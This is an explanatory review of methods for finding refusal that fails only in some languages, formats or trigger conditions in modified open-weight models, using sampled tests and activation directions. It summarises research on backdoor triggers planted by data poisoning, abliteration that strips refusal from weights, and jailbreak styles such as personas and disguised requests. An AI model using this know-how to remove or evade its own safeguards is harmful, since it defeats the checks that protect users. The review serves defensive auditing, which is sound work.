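# Checking a model's activations for refusal suppressed only in some languages, formats or triggers

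## How refusal can fail only under some conditions, and why sampled prompts miss it

Companies that release language models usually train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or building a weapon. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights (the numbers that make up the model) and change them. People do this by fine-tuning (training the model further on their own examples) or merging (combining the weights of several models). Both can weaken refusal. If refusal weakens everywhere, an ordinary safety test will show it. But a modified model may instead have conditional suppression, where it still refuses in ordinary tests and complies only when the request is in another language, asks for an unusual format or contains a certain phrase. Testers can look for this by sending prompts and reading the replies, or by measuring what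 happens inside the model while it processes a prompt.

Such a review involves up to three models. The candidate model is the third-party fine-tune or merge whose safety is in doubt. The reference model is the released, safety-trained model from which the candidate claims to descend. Behind both stands the pretrained model, which has learned to continue text but has had no instruction or safety training. (Some papers call the reference model the "base model"; others keep that name for the pretrained one.)

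### A harmless fine-tune that got worse in Korean

In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small open multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless instructions with answers, 600 each in English, Korean and Chinese. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the model the same 291 harmful requests in each language, and a guard model labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The share of Korean replies labelled unsafe rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, averaged over three training runs. In English, the share started at 6.9% and rose by 0.9 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. A team that retested only in English would have missed the rise in unsafe Korean replies, though it might have noticed that outright refusals had dropped by about five points.

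The flagged share in Korean still reached about 18% with no Korean in the training data, so a reviewer cannot tell from the training languages which languages to test.

Part of the rise came from how the guard scored the answers. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers from one of the training runs without knowing which model had written them. They found rises of 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 points, compared with the guard's 14.1. One of the authors, reading smaller samples, detected no rise. The guard also flagged the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to harmless prompts 5.5 points more often, which suggests that it reacted partly to a change in style. The loss in Korean is probably real but smaller than the guard measured.

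### Where such gaps come from

Some gaps in refusal already exist in the reference model. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as Meta released it, complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that the much newer Gemma-4-31B still answered harmful requests directly in up to 24.5% of the replies it gave without calling a tool, most often in Igbo. A developer who fine-tunes such a model without working on safety passes the gap on to the candidate. A reviewer who only compares the candidate with the reference will find no change and may wrongly conclude that the candidate refuses reliably.

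Other gaps are accidents of fine-tuning, as in the Korean case. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) report the widest study of these in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 1,000 harmless examples in each of nine languages, then tested some 350 models on 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language of the fine-tuning. Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many of the Portuguese requests after it was tuned on Portuguese. Yet tuning this model in languages other than English generally lowered its compliance in English. An English test can also understate the damage. After a fairly gentle Portuguese fine-tune, the compliance rate of the smaller Gemma-3-1B (the share of harmful requests that it answers) rose from 30.2% to 36.8% in English and from 17.7% to 42.5% in Portuguese.

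These results don't show how to predict which language refusal will be weak in. Llama-3.2-3B complied more often in English after every fine-tune, but compliance in the tuning language rose for only about half of the languages. Scores on a general knowledge test weren't a reliable warning either, since they moved in the same direction as compliance in some models and in the opposite direction in others.

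Merging models can also damage safety behavior, though there is less evidence here that the loss is conditional. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two versions of one small model, one trained to grade how harmful a prompt is and one trained to refuse. With each of four standard merging methods, the merged model still refused 81–85% of adversarial prompts, but its accuracy at grading harm fell from 77% to 13% or less. The refusal training had changed the weights in each layer four to five times as much as the grading training, and the larger change dominated the merge. When they retrained the refusing version on far less data, one of the four methods produced a merge that refused only 29.2% of the attacks. They also cite Hammoud and colleagues (2024), who found that a single misaligned parent can compromise a merge of otherwise safe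 models. None of this work compared languages or formats, but it shows that a merge can keep one safety trait of its parents and lose another, which makes a partial loss of refusal plausible.

Training can also accidentally create something that works like a trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary helpful chat and computer code with hidden security flaws. Earlier work had shown that training on such code alone makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. With helpful chat mixed in, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard test questions were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, misaligned answers to the same questions rose to 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code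 and 25.0% for one trained on 90%. In a separate experiment, they trained models on the insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behavior. Even after all 10,000, models could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from the code data. Both experiments measured malicious answers to innocent questions rather than compliance with harmful requests, so they bear on refusal only by analogy. The analogy is close, though, because the Python string instruction exposed misalignment under a format that safety testers would be unlikely to try.

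Finally, someone who controls part of the training data may create the gap deliberately, by teaching the model to comply when a chosen word, phrase or context (a trigger in the strict sense) appears. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes models that refuse harmful requests normally unless the trigger is present. They mostly refuse even when a prompt contains a similar phrase, so a tester who guesses close to the trigger is unlikely to find the gap.

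The origin of the condition matters to a reviewer because it determines whether anyone would think to test for it. A team with enough time can list languages and common output formats and test them one by one, but someone who plants a trigger will choose one that isn't on the list.

### How many modified models there are

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, for names, tags and descriptions containing words such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". An abliterated model is one whose weights somebody has edited to remove its ability to refuse. By September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with about 43 million recorded downloads. Sokhansanj then tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified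 ones with 19.2%. The preprint reported 74.1% and 18.8%, so later papers quote a range of 74–80% for modified models. The number of modified models has since grown. According to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models under "abliterated" alone, up from about 600 in 2024.

A repository is not always a distinct model, since some large accounts seem mainly to convert and repackage other people's work. The keywords also included "roleplay", which does not necessarily mean that anyone removed a model's refusals. The control group had only five original models, one of which complied with 39% of the prompts. More important for conditional suppression, the search could find only models that are openly labeled. A fine-tune that fails to refuse only in Korean, or only when a planted trigger appears, carries no such label, so the survey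 cannot be used to estimate how many of those exist.

It does show how they might come about. The most compliant model in the test was a merge that included another uncensored model from the same test, and it refused less than that model did. Thousands of uncensored models are available, so a merge whose source models are uncertain may well contain one.

### What a clean test proves

If a model fails on a share *p* of some kind of prompt, and a tester draws *n* prompts of that kind independently, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the largest failure rate consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence. For large *n* this is about 3/*n*, so 300 prompts without an unsafe reply bound the failure rate at about 1%.

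The 1% bound applies only to the kind of prompt the tester sampled. Three hundred clean replies in English don't limit the possible failure rate in Korean. If the same 300 prompts are spread evenly over ten languages, each language gets 30, and a clean result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5% in any one of them. Keeping the 1% bound for every combination of ten languages, five output formats and four personas would take 60,000 prompts.

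For a rare trigger the arithmetic is much worse. Take a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million and always works when it occurs:

| Prompts, all answered safely | Failure rate still possible for that kind of prompt (95% confidence) | Chance that the sample contained the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.003% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 95% |

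Even a large safety test of 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing this trigger, which causes a failure on only one prompt in a million. The 0.03% bound in the same row is consistent with this, because the actual failure rate is far below it. But the overall rate doesn't measure the risk from someone who knows the trigger and can use it every time.

Real tests need more prompts than the formula suggests, because few models give no unsafe replies at all and the reviewer has to detect a rise from the reference model's rate. In the Tiny Aya experiment, the 95% interval for the English change ran from −1.8 to +3.8 points, so 291 prompts could not rule out a rise of three points. The results also depend on who or what judges the replies. Sokhansanj compared five language-model judges with hand labels on 300 replies, and their agreement with the labels on whether a reply complied ranged from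 68.3% to 99.7%. Benchmark prompts are also not a random sample of what people will ask, and a developer who knows the benchmark can train a model to refuse those prompts in particular.

### Reading the model from inside

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, called the activation. Each layer takes a running vector, called the residual stream, as input and adds its own result to it. By the last token of a prompt, the residual stream contains information about the whole request, so researchers usually measure activations there, just before the model begins to reply.

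Researchers summarize a model's thousands of activation values by looking for a direction. They run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, average each set's activations at one layer and token position, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The resulting vector points from "harmless" toward "harmful". Each layer and token position gives a different vector, and researchers choose one as the refusal direction because adding or removing it changes whether the model refuses.

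Projection measures how far a new activation lies along the arrow. To compute it, one scales the arrow to length 1, multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. For example, with two numbers instead of thousands, a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of (5, 10) give 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. If harmful prompts average 12 on this scale and harmless ones average 4, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group, then the separation, which is the distance between the two averages, is four standard deviations.

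A linear probe works on the same numbers but learns its direction from labelled examples, by adjusting one weight for each number in the activation until the weighted sum tells the two groups apart. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) distinguishes probing from scanning a model. A probe normally tests whether the model represents a particular request as harmful, while a scan uses a fixed set of prompts to test whether the model still separates harmful from harmless requests as a safety-trained model should.

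All of this requires the model's weights. A company that offers a model only through an online service normally returns text, not activations, so an outsider could not have made these measurements on the GPT-4o models of Dubiński and colleagues. A comparison also requires the reference model's weights, preferably at the same numerical precision. Many people run compressed copies, and compression alone can change behavior. When Nikkumbh and colleagues loaded the unmodified Tiny Aya model in one common 4-bit format, the flagged share rose by 2.9 percentage points across four languages, but a different 4-bit format produced no detectable change.

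Messenger argues that behavioral tests are slow, incomplete and easy to evade. The complaint about speed is the weakest, since Messenger's own test of 20 prompts took two or three minutes per model. Incomplete coverage is a serious problem, but checking activations may not solve it. One uncensored fine-tune in Messenger's study complied with almost everything, even though its internal separation and direction were nearly the same as a safe model's.

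Nikkumbh and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the model's activations almost the same distance along the refusal direction for Korean and English prompts (about 3.5 units, with a difference of only 0.08), even though its replies changed much more in Korean. Perhaps Korean requests started closer to the point where the model stops refusing (the original model refused 59.8% of them, against 71.1% in English), so the same shift reduced refusals more. Their experiment does not test this explanation. Hawkins and colleagues also found that the size of the internal change alone is a poor guide to the change in compliance. In five of their six models, fine-tuning in English moved the harmful–harmless direction the furthest, yet it often changed compliance the least.

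A prompt without the trigger may never activate the computation that the trigger controls. If fine-tuning leaves a detectable change in the activations even on such prompts, a few dozen ordinary English prompts could reveal that refusal fails in Korean or after a phrase nobody has guessed, and reviewers would have much less need to sample the right condition. If the change appears only when the condition is present, the reviewer still has to find the condition. Activations then help less, by giving a graded measurement for each prompt, while a reply shows only whether the model refused. For each method, it therefore matters whether it can reveal the loss of refusal without the condition in the prompt.

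## What to measure: recognizing harm and deciding to refuse are different signals

When a safety-trained model processes a harmful request, its activations contain information about whether the request is harmful and whether the model will refuse. Researchers at first treated these as one signal, because on ordinary prompts the model refuses nearly everything it recognizes as harmful, so the two almost always agree. They differ in a model that has lost refusal, which still recognizes harmful requests but doesn't refuse them, so a reviewer has to know which signal a measurement detects.

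### How researchers find the refusal direction

The standard method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each. A chat model receives the user's text inside a chat template, which is a set of special tokens marking where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Some of these tokens come after the user's last word. Arditi and colleagues read the activations there. For layer *l* and token position *i*, the difference in means is

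*r*(*l*, *i*) = *μ*(*l*, *i*) − *ν*(*l*, *i*)

where *μ* is the mean activation over the harmful prompts and *ν* the mean over the harmless ones. The length of *r* is the distance between the two averages.

A model with 32 layers and five template tokens after the request has 160 candidate vectors. Arditi and colleagues chose among them by their effect on the model's behavior. They removed each vector's component from the activations on 32 more harmful prompts to see whether the model stopped refusing, and added the vector on 32 more harmless prompts to see whether it started. They scored refusal from only the first token of the reply, as the log-odds that it was a typical refusal opening, such as the "I" of "I cannot".

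The chosen vector was the one whose removal reduced refusal most, among those that met three conditions. Adding the vector had to make refusal more likely than not on harmless prompts. Removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) below 0.1. The vector also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because one from the last layers might represent little more than the word "I".

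The best token position and layer to read activations from differed between models. The last token was best in nine of the 13 models, and the chosen layer ranged from 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B to 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. A reviewer therefore has to repeat the search for each model family.

The models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. When the researchers removed the direction, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, responding that the information could be dangerous. These interventions are stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, which shows only that a direction correlates with refusal.

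Arditi and colleagues described their result as an existence proof and said that their extraction method was probably not the best one. The first-token score is an obvious weakness because it can count "I can do that!" as a refusal and miss "Here's why I cannot help", as Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) point out in *COSMIC*. A list of English openings would also help little with replies in Korean or in computer code.

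COSMIC selects a refusal direction from the model's activations, without using its reply. It compares activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For each candidate vector, it checks whether adding the vector to activations from harmless prompts makes them resemble those from harmful prompts, and whether removing it from activations from harmful prompts makes them resemble those from harmless ones. It compares them only in the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless activations are least alike. On eight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the chosen directions controlled refusal about as well as those from the earlier method. COSMIC also worked on weakly aligned models and on models that the researchers had manipulated into refusing everything.

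But COSMIC assumes that harmful prompts put the model into a refusing state. If a candidate model recognizes harm and complies anyway, the same calculation might return a direction for harm instead of refusal. It seems safer to extract the direction from the reference model, because a reviewer can read its responses to confirm that it refuses.

### Evidence that the two signals are separate

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models refused much less often when they deleted the template tokens that follow the user's request, although the request had not changed. Perhaps the harm signal forms while the model processes the request, and the refusal signal forms only at the template tokens.

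To test this, they collected harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. They compared activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template. At the end of the request, the accepted harmful prompts lay closer to other harmful prompts, and the refused harmless prompts lay closer to other harmless ones. At the end of the template, the accepted harmful prompts lay closer to accepted harmless prompts, and the refused harmless prompts lay closer to refused harmful ones. So activations at the first position grouped prompts by harmfulness, and activations at the second grouped them by whether the model would refuse.

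The difference in means at the end of the request gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either direction to a harmless prompt made the model refuse, so the researchers still had to show that the two directions do different things.

They designed a task in which the harmfulness and refusal directions should have opposite effects. The prompt states that a user wants to make a cake, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Without intervention, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No". When the user wanted to make a bomb, the model normally answered "Certainly", and either subtracting the harmfulness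 direction or adding the refusal direction changed this to "No".

The refusal half of this test is hard to interpret because "No" is both the correct answer about the cake and a word a model might use to refuse. A reader commenting on the team's forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, raised the related objection that answering "No" to a question is not declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may indeed be shallow and mainly produce refusal words. The harmfulness half doesn't have this problem, because the harmfulness signal pushed the model toward "Certainly", while a signal that merely made it refuse would have pushed it toward "No".

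I would therefore treat the separation between recognizing harm and deciding to refuse as well supported, and the name "refusal direction" as a description of what happens when the direction is added to a model's activations. This is mostly good enough for a reviewer, who wants to know something close to whether a reply opens with a refusal. But a candidate model that begins with "I can't help with that" and then helps could still have a normal projection onto the refusal direction.

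### Why a harmfulness probe is the wrong instrument

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. They report that this hardly changed the models' internal judgment of harmfulness, so a probe for harmfulness would have given almost the same readings before and after the models stopped refusing.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) found the same thing in 12 small models, which were the pretrained, instruction-tuned and abliterated versions of one model from each of four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3). For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted a harm direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and tested it on 670 harmful and 750 harmless ones. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and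 a perfect score is 1.

The directions averaged 0.982. According to the paper, the abliterated models matched their instruction-tuned counterparts within 0.003, though that figure fits the average better than the worst case. The gap was 0.007 for Qwen2.5 (0.988 against 0.981) and smaller in the other families, and with the simpler difference in means the largest gap was 0.014. This hardly affects the conclusion, because a harm probe still scored at least 0.974 on every model whose refusal direction had been removed from its weights.

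The pretrained models scored between 0.970 and 0.987, so models develop much of their ability to tell harmful text from harmless text before safety training. An exploratory post, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, offers some causal evidence for this in OLMo, an open model with public training checkpoints. Harmfulness directions taken from late in pretraining had a modest effect on the finished instruction-tuned model, though directions from later stages of training worked much better.

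This persistence helps with blocking harmful prompts. Zhao's team built a detector called Latent Guard on the harmfulness signal. On requests disguised with persuasive language, it reached 75% accuracy in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. In a review of a candidate model, however, the signal is misleading because it stays high even if the model complies with everything. The uncensored fine-tune in Messenger's study may have been such a case, since it complied with almost every request despite a nearly normal separation.

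Llorente-Saguer tested single-turn English prompts on models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, except for an extension to 9 billion in Qwen3.5. The comparison with abliterated models used only the reading over the words of the prompt. That comparison shows that a harm probe misses the loss of refusal, but it doesn't show that a reading at the end of the prompt would have caught it.

A difference in means picks up any systematic difference between the harmful and harmless prompt sets, even one unrelated to harm. The harmful prompts from the AdvBench benchmark all ended in a full stop and the harmless ones almost never did, so a classifier that used only the final punctuation separated them with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before running the experiment.

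### Which tokens and layers to read

In the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer compared a harm direction read over the words of the prompt with Arditi's direction, which is read at the last token of the template. At the same layer, the two directions were about 73 degrees apart (cosine similarity 0.29). Removing Arditi's direction from the activations and refitting changed AUROC by at most 0.020 over the words of the prompt, but lowered it by 0.19 to 0.40 at the end of the prompt.

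The 73 degrees between the two readings may partly reflect how they are computed, not only a difference between harm and refusal. One takes the largest value that each number in the activation reaches anywhere in the prompt, and the other takes the values at a single token. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the readings reflect two features or one feature measured in two ways.

High accuracy at separating harmful from harmless prompts doesn't show whether a direction tracks harm recognition or refusal. The end-of-prompt direction separated them with an average AUROC of 0.991, as good as the harm direction, because these models refuse most harmful prompts, so either signal will sort them. To tell which signal a direction tracks, a reviewer needs prompts on which the two disagree, such as harmful requests that the model accepts or harmless ones that it refuses.

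The layer also affects how easily the two signals can be told apart. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed the harm and refusal directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They were most alike around layer 12, nearly perpendicular in the late layers, and easiest to separate around layer 27. Arditi's selection procedure had picked layer 12 for the closely related Llama-3 8B. If the two models behave alike, the direction that best controls refusal in Llama-3 8B comes from a layer where refusal and harm are hard to tell apart. A reviewer may want that direction for experiments that switch refusal on and off, and one from a later layer for measuring whether refusal has been lost.

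Chua and colleagues took measurements at layer 27 on prompts that had gotten the unmodified model to comply instead of refusing. Prompts that assigned the model a persona had high harm scores but low refusal projections. Requests disguised as code lowered both, so they resembled harmless prompts. Requests reworded to sound innocent lowered the harm score but left the refusal projection high, and the model complied anyway. Checking only refusal projections would have missed the problem with those reworded requests, so recording the harm score as well is useful, even though it can't detect lost refusal alone.

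Chua and colleagues also read activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply, where signs of harm reappeared for all three kinds of prompt, though more weakly for the code. A reviewer who finds low readings on both directions at the end of a prompt can let the model begin its answer and measure again.

### Carrying a direction from one model to another

Extracting the direction from the reference model and applying it to the candidate works only if the direction still means the same thing there. Llorente-Saguer tested this for harm directions, by taking the one fitted on each pretrained model and scoring the other two versions with it:

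| Family | Angle between pretrained and instruction-tuned directions | AUROC on the instruction-tuned model, pretrained direction | AUROC, its own direction | Angle between instruction-tuned and abliterated directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 | 0.975 | 21° |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 | 0.987 | 11° |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.978 | 0.988 | 42° |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.922 | 0.979 | 26° |

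In three model families, the harm direction fitted on the pretrained model lost at most 0.010 AUROC when applied to the instruction-tuned model. In Gemma-3, instruction tuning had turned the direction by 73 degrees (the match with the other angle is a coincidence). The old direction lost 0.057 AUROC there, and its detection rate fell far more under a strict limit on false alarms. A new direction fitted on the tuned Gemma-3 worked as well as in the other families, so the model still recognized harm, but the old direction no longer matched how it represented harm. Llorente-Saguer has no explanation for why Gemma-3 differs.

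The step from an instruction-tuned model to its abliterated version is closer to what a reviewer faces. Transferring the harm direction across that step lowered the score by at most 0.003 in every family, including Llama-3.2, where the direction rotated by 42 degrees. A large angle between two models' directions therefore does not by itself indicate damage. However, these results concern harm directions, and a fine-tune could move the refusal direction more. Fitting a new direction on the candidate model and comparing it with the transferred one guards against mistaking a rotated direction for a lost one.

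### One refusal direction or several

Arditi's title speaks of a single direction, and several later papers dispute it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by gradient descent, which adjusts a vector in small steps until it has the desired effect on the model's replies. They searched for sets of perpendicular vectors *b*₁ to *b*ₙ such that every mixture

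*r* = *λ*₁*b*₁ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ, with no *λ* below zero,

controls refusal. Such a set of mixtures is a cone. With two vectors it is the quarter of a plane between them. They found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although with more dimensions a growing share of the mixtures worked poorly, especially in small models.

Perpendicular vectors can still depend on each other. When the researchers removed one from the activations, the other often weakened in later layers, because each layer computes its output from everything before it. They therefore call two directions representationally independent only if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. Even by this stricter standard, they found several directions that each affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these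 directions together weakened refusal further, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing Arditi's direction.

An optimizer can find vectors that a model never uses on real prompts, even though adding or removing them changes its behavior. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this concern by showing that text added to a prompt could reduce the model's activation along one of the independent directions, which bypassed refusal 36% of the time. They acknowledge that they optimized every direction toward the same target replies, so their search may have missed quite different mechanisms.

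*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The categories included hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete requests and requests that treat the model as human. The directions for hate speech and crime were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that sound dangerous were unrelated (−0.06). Most of the variation is thus between refusing because a request is harmful and refusing for some other reason.

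Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless, but the wording of the refusals differed. Joad and colleagues illustrate four styles of refusal, each from a different direction. Replies across the full set included reminders that the model is not human, terse confusion, claims that the task is impossible, moral objections and warnings about the law. They conclude that the directions act as a single control that produces different styles of refusal. However, at the strength for which they give full figures, Gemma refused at least 98% of the harmful prompts and 88% of the harmless ones, which leaves little room for the directions to differ in refusal rate.

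To examine the features underlying the directions, they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation down into a few active features out of many thousands. Of the 16,384 features at one layer of Gemma, 517 ranked among the 1,000 most associated with refusal in all 11 categories. Others ranked that high in only one or two. The shared features would explain why the directions behave alike when added, and the remaining features would explain the differences in style.

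Removing directions gave a less uniform result. The unmodified models refused half of the harmful test prompts. After Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from harmful requests, Gemma refused between 0% and 15% of the test prompts, but Llama still refused 35% to 48%. They suggest that Llama has redundant routes to refusal. They may also have removed a poorly chosen direction, since they took it from a fixed position and middle layers in each model instead of selecting it by its effects. Arditi and colleagues had selected a direction by its effects for an earlier Llama 3 model, with much greater success.

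These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. One direction can be enough to switch refusal on and off without being the only part of the model on which refusal depends. For a reviewer the second point counts more. Suppose that a candidate has lost an amount *c* along a refusal direction *b*₂, and the reviewer measures only *b*₁, which is perpendicular to it. The reading is then

*b*₁ · (*x* − *c* *b*₂) = *b*₁ · *x*

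and does not change at all, although the model may refuse less. If the two directions interact, later layers may show some of the loss. If they are representationally independent, they probably won't.

Checking a single direction can also raise a false alarm, because a model may still refuse without using that direction. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-2 7B, it complied with 79.9% of a set of harmful requests if it had no system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text). With its default system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, it complied with only 22.6%. They suspect that the model refused by following those instructions, which would not need the refusal direction.

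A reviewer can reduce both errors by measuring several directions and comparing the readings with the model's replies. The directions could include one for each category of harm and a few found by Wollschläger's method. None of these studies tested a model that had lost refusal only under certain conditions, so how much this would help is unknown.

### An example in two dimensions

Imagine a model whose activations consist of two numbers. The harm direction is (1, 0), so the harm score is just the first number. The refusal direction is (0.28, 0.96), which has length 1 and lies about 74 degrees from the harm direction, close to the angle that Llorente-Saguer measured. The candidate refuses ordinary harmful requests but complies when they ask for the answer as a table. The invented averages are:

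| Prompts | Average activation | Harm score | Refusal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, either format | (2, 2) | 2 | 2.48 |
| Harmful, ordinary format | (10, 10) | 10 | 12.40 |
| Harmful, answer as a table | (10, 2) | 10 | 4.72 |

If each score has a standard deviation of 2 within each group, the harm score separates harmful from harmless prompts by four standard deviations in both formats. If the scores are also normally distributed, that separation gives an AUROC of 0.998, so a harm probe would not reveal a problem. The separation in refusal projection falls from 4.96 standard deviations to 1.12, and its AUROC falls from nearly 1 to 0.79.

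Even for the table requests, the refusal projection of harmful prompts stays 2.24 above that of harmless ones. The whole difference comes from the harm score, which has a weight of 0.28 in the refusal direction (0.28 × 8 = 2.24). The second number is 2 in both groups, so none of the difference is left-over refusal. If the reviewer measures only the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the harm direction, which here is the second number, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts falls from 8 to 0.

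## How well the refusal direction holds across languages

A reviewer who suspects that a candidate model refuses less in Korean could fit the refusal direction on English prompts and then measure how strongly the activations on Korean prompts project onto it. This works only if the same direction represents refusal in both languages, which is usually true where the reference model refuses reliably. Where the reference model often complies with harmful requests, as many do in Yoruba or Amharic, projections can be low before anyone modifies the model, so a low projection doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning removed anything.

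Researchers call a language high-resource or low-resource depending on how much training text exists in it. A common measure is the language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. German and Japanese are high-resource, with more than 1% of pages each, Swahili and Yoruba are low-resource, with less than 0.1% each, and Korean, Arabic and Hindi fall in between.

### Moving a direction from one language to another

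*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* introduced PolyRefuse, a set of harmful and harmless prompts in 14 languages. The researchers used Google Translate to translate the English prompts into the other 13 languages, with 572 harmful test prompts in each. They fitted refusal directions using the method of Arditi and colleagues, but scored refusal by checking for the words each model typically uses to begin a refusal in the prompt's language.

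Removing the English direction raised compliance in every language, in models from four families. Removing a direction fitted on German, Chinese or Thai prompts instead raised compliance to about 90% or higher in all the languages in which the models had refused reliably. Adding a direction lowered compliance. With the English direction added, Gemma-2-9B complied with none of the harmful prompts in most languages.

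The refusal directions for different languages probably transfer because they are nearly parallel. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were most similar around layer 12, where the researchers had extracted them.

Yoruba was the exception. Gemma-2-9B complied with 57% of the harmful Yoruba prompts before any intervention. Removing the English direction raised compliance to 87%, and adding the direction lowered compliance only to 28%. A direction fitted on Yoruba prompts had little effect in most other languages. The researchers therefore limit their claim to "safety-aligned" languages, those in which the model already refuses reliably.

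Before fitting each direction, they discarded harmful prompts that the model seemed likely to answer, judging by the first token of its reply. This is reasonable for studying refusal, but it would be a mistake when reviewing a candidate model, because it would remove the prompts that reveal the loss of refusal.

The researchers also used the silhouette score to measure how well the activations for harmful and harmless prompts separate. For each activation, *a* is its average distance to the others in its own group, and *b* is its average distance to those in the other group. The score is *b* − *a* divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, averaged over all activations. It is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap.

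| Language | Llama-3.1-8B: silhouette | Llama-3.1-8B: compliance | Gemma-2-9B: silhouette | Gemma-2-9B: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 1.9% | 0.306 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.218 | 3.5% | 0.288 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 11.9% | 0.283 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.241 | 10.0% | 0.276 | 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 82.9% | 0.230 | 56.6% |

Both models separate the prompts best in English, and the researchers argue that weaker separation in other languages explains the higher compliance there. The Gemma figures fit this explanation, but in Llama, Yoruba prompts separate better than German ones even though the model complied far more often in Yoruba. Qwen2.5-7B shows the same mismatch. The researchers suggest that the Yoruba prompts form compact groups, which raises the silhouette score even when the groups lie close together. Whatever the cause, a reviewer can't use silhouette scores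 to rank languages by safety.

### Directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so it might have been a special case. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, adding Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The unmodified model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

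These different starting points make raw changes misleading. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir by only 9.8 percentage points, but it could not have risen by more than 12.1. Ivanova therefore divides the change by the room that was left:

normalized effect = (*c*_after − *c*_before) / (1 − *c*_before)

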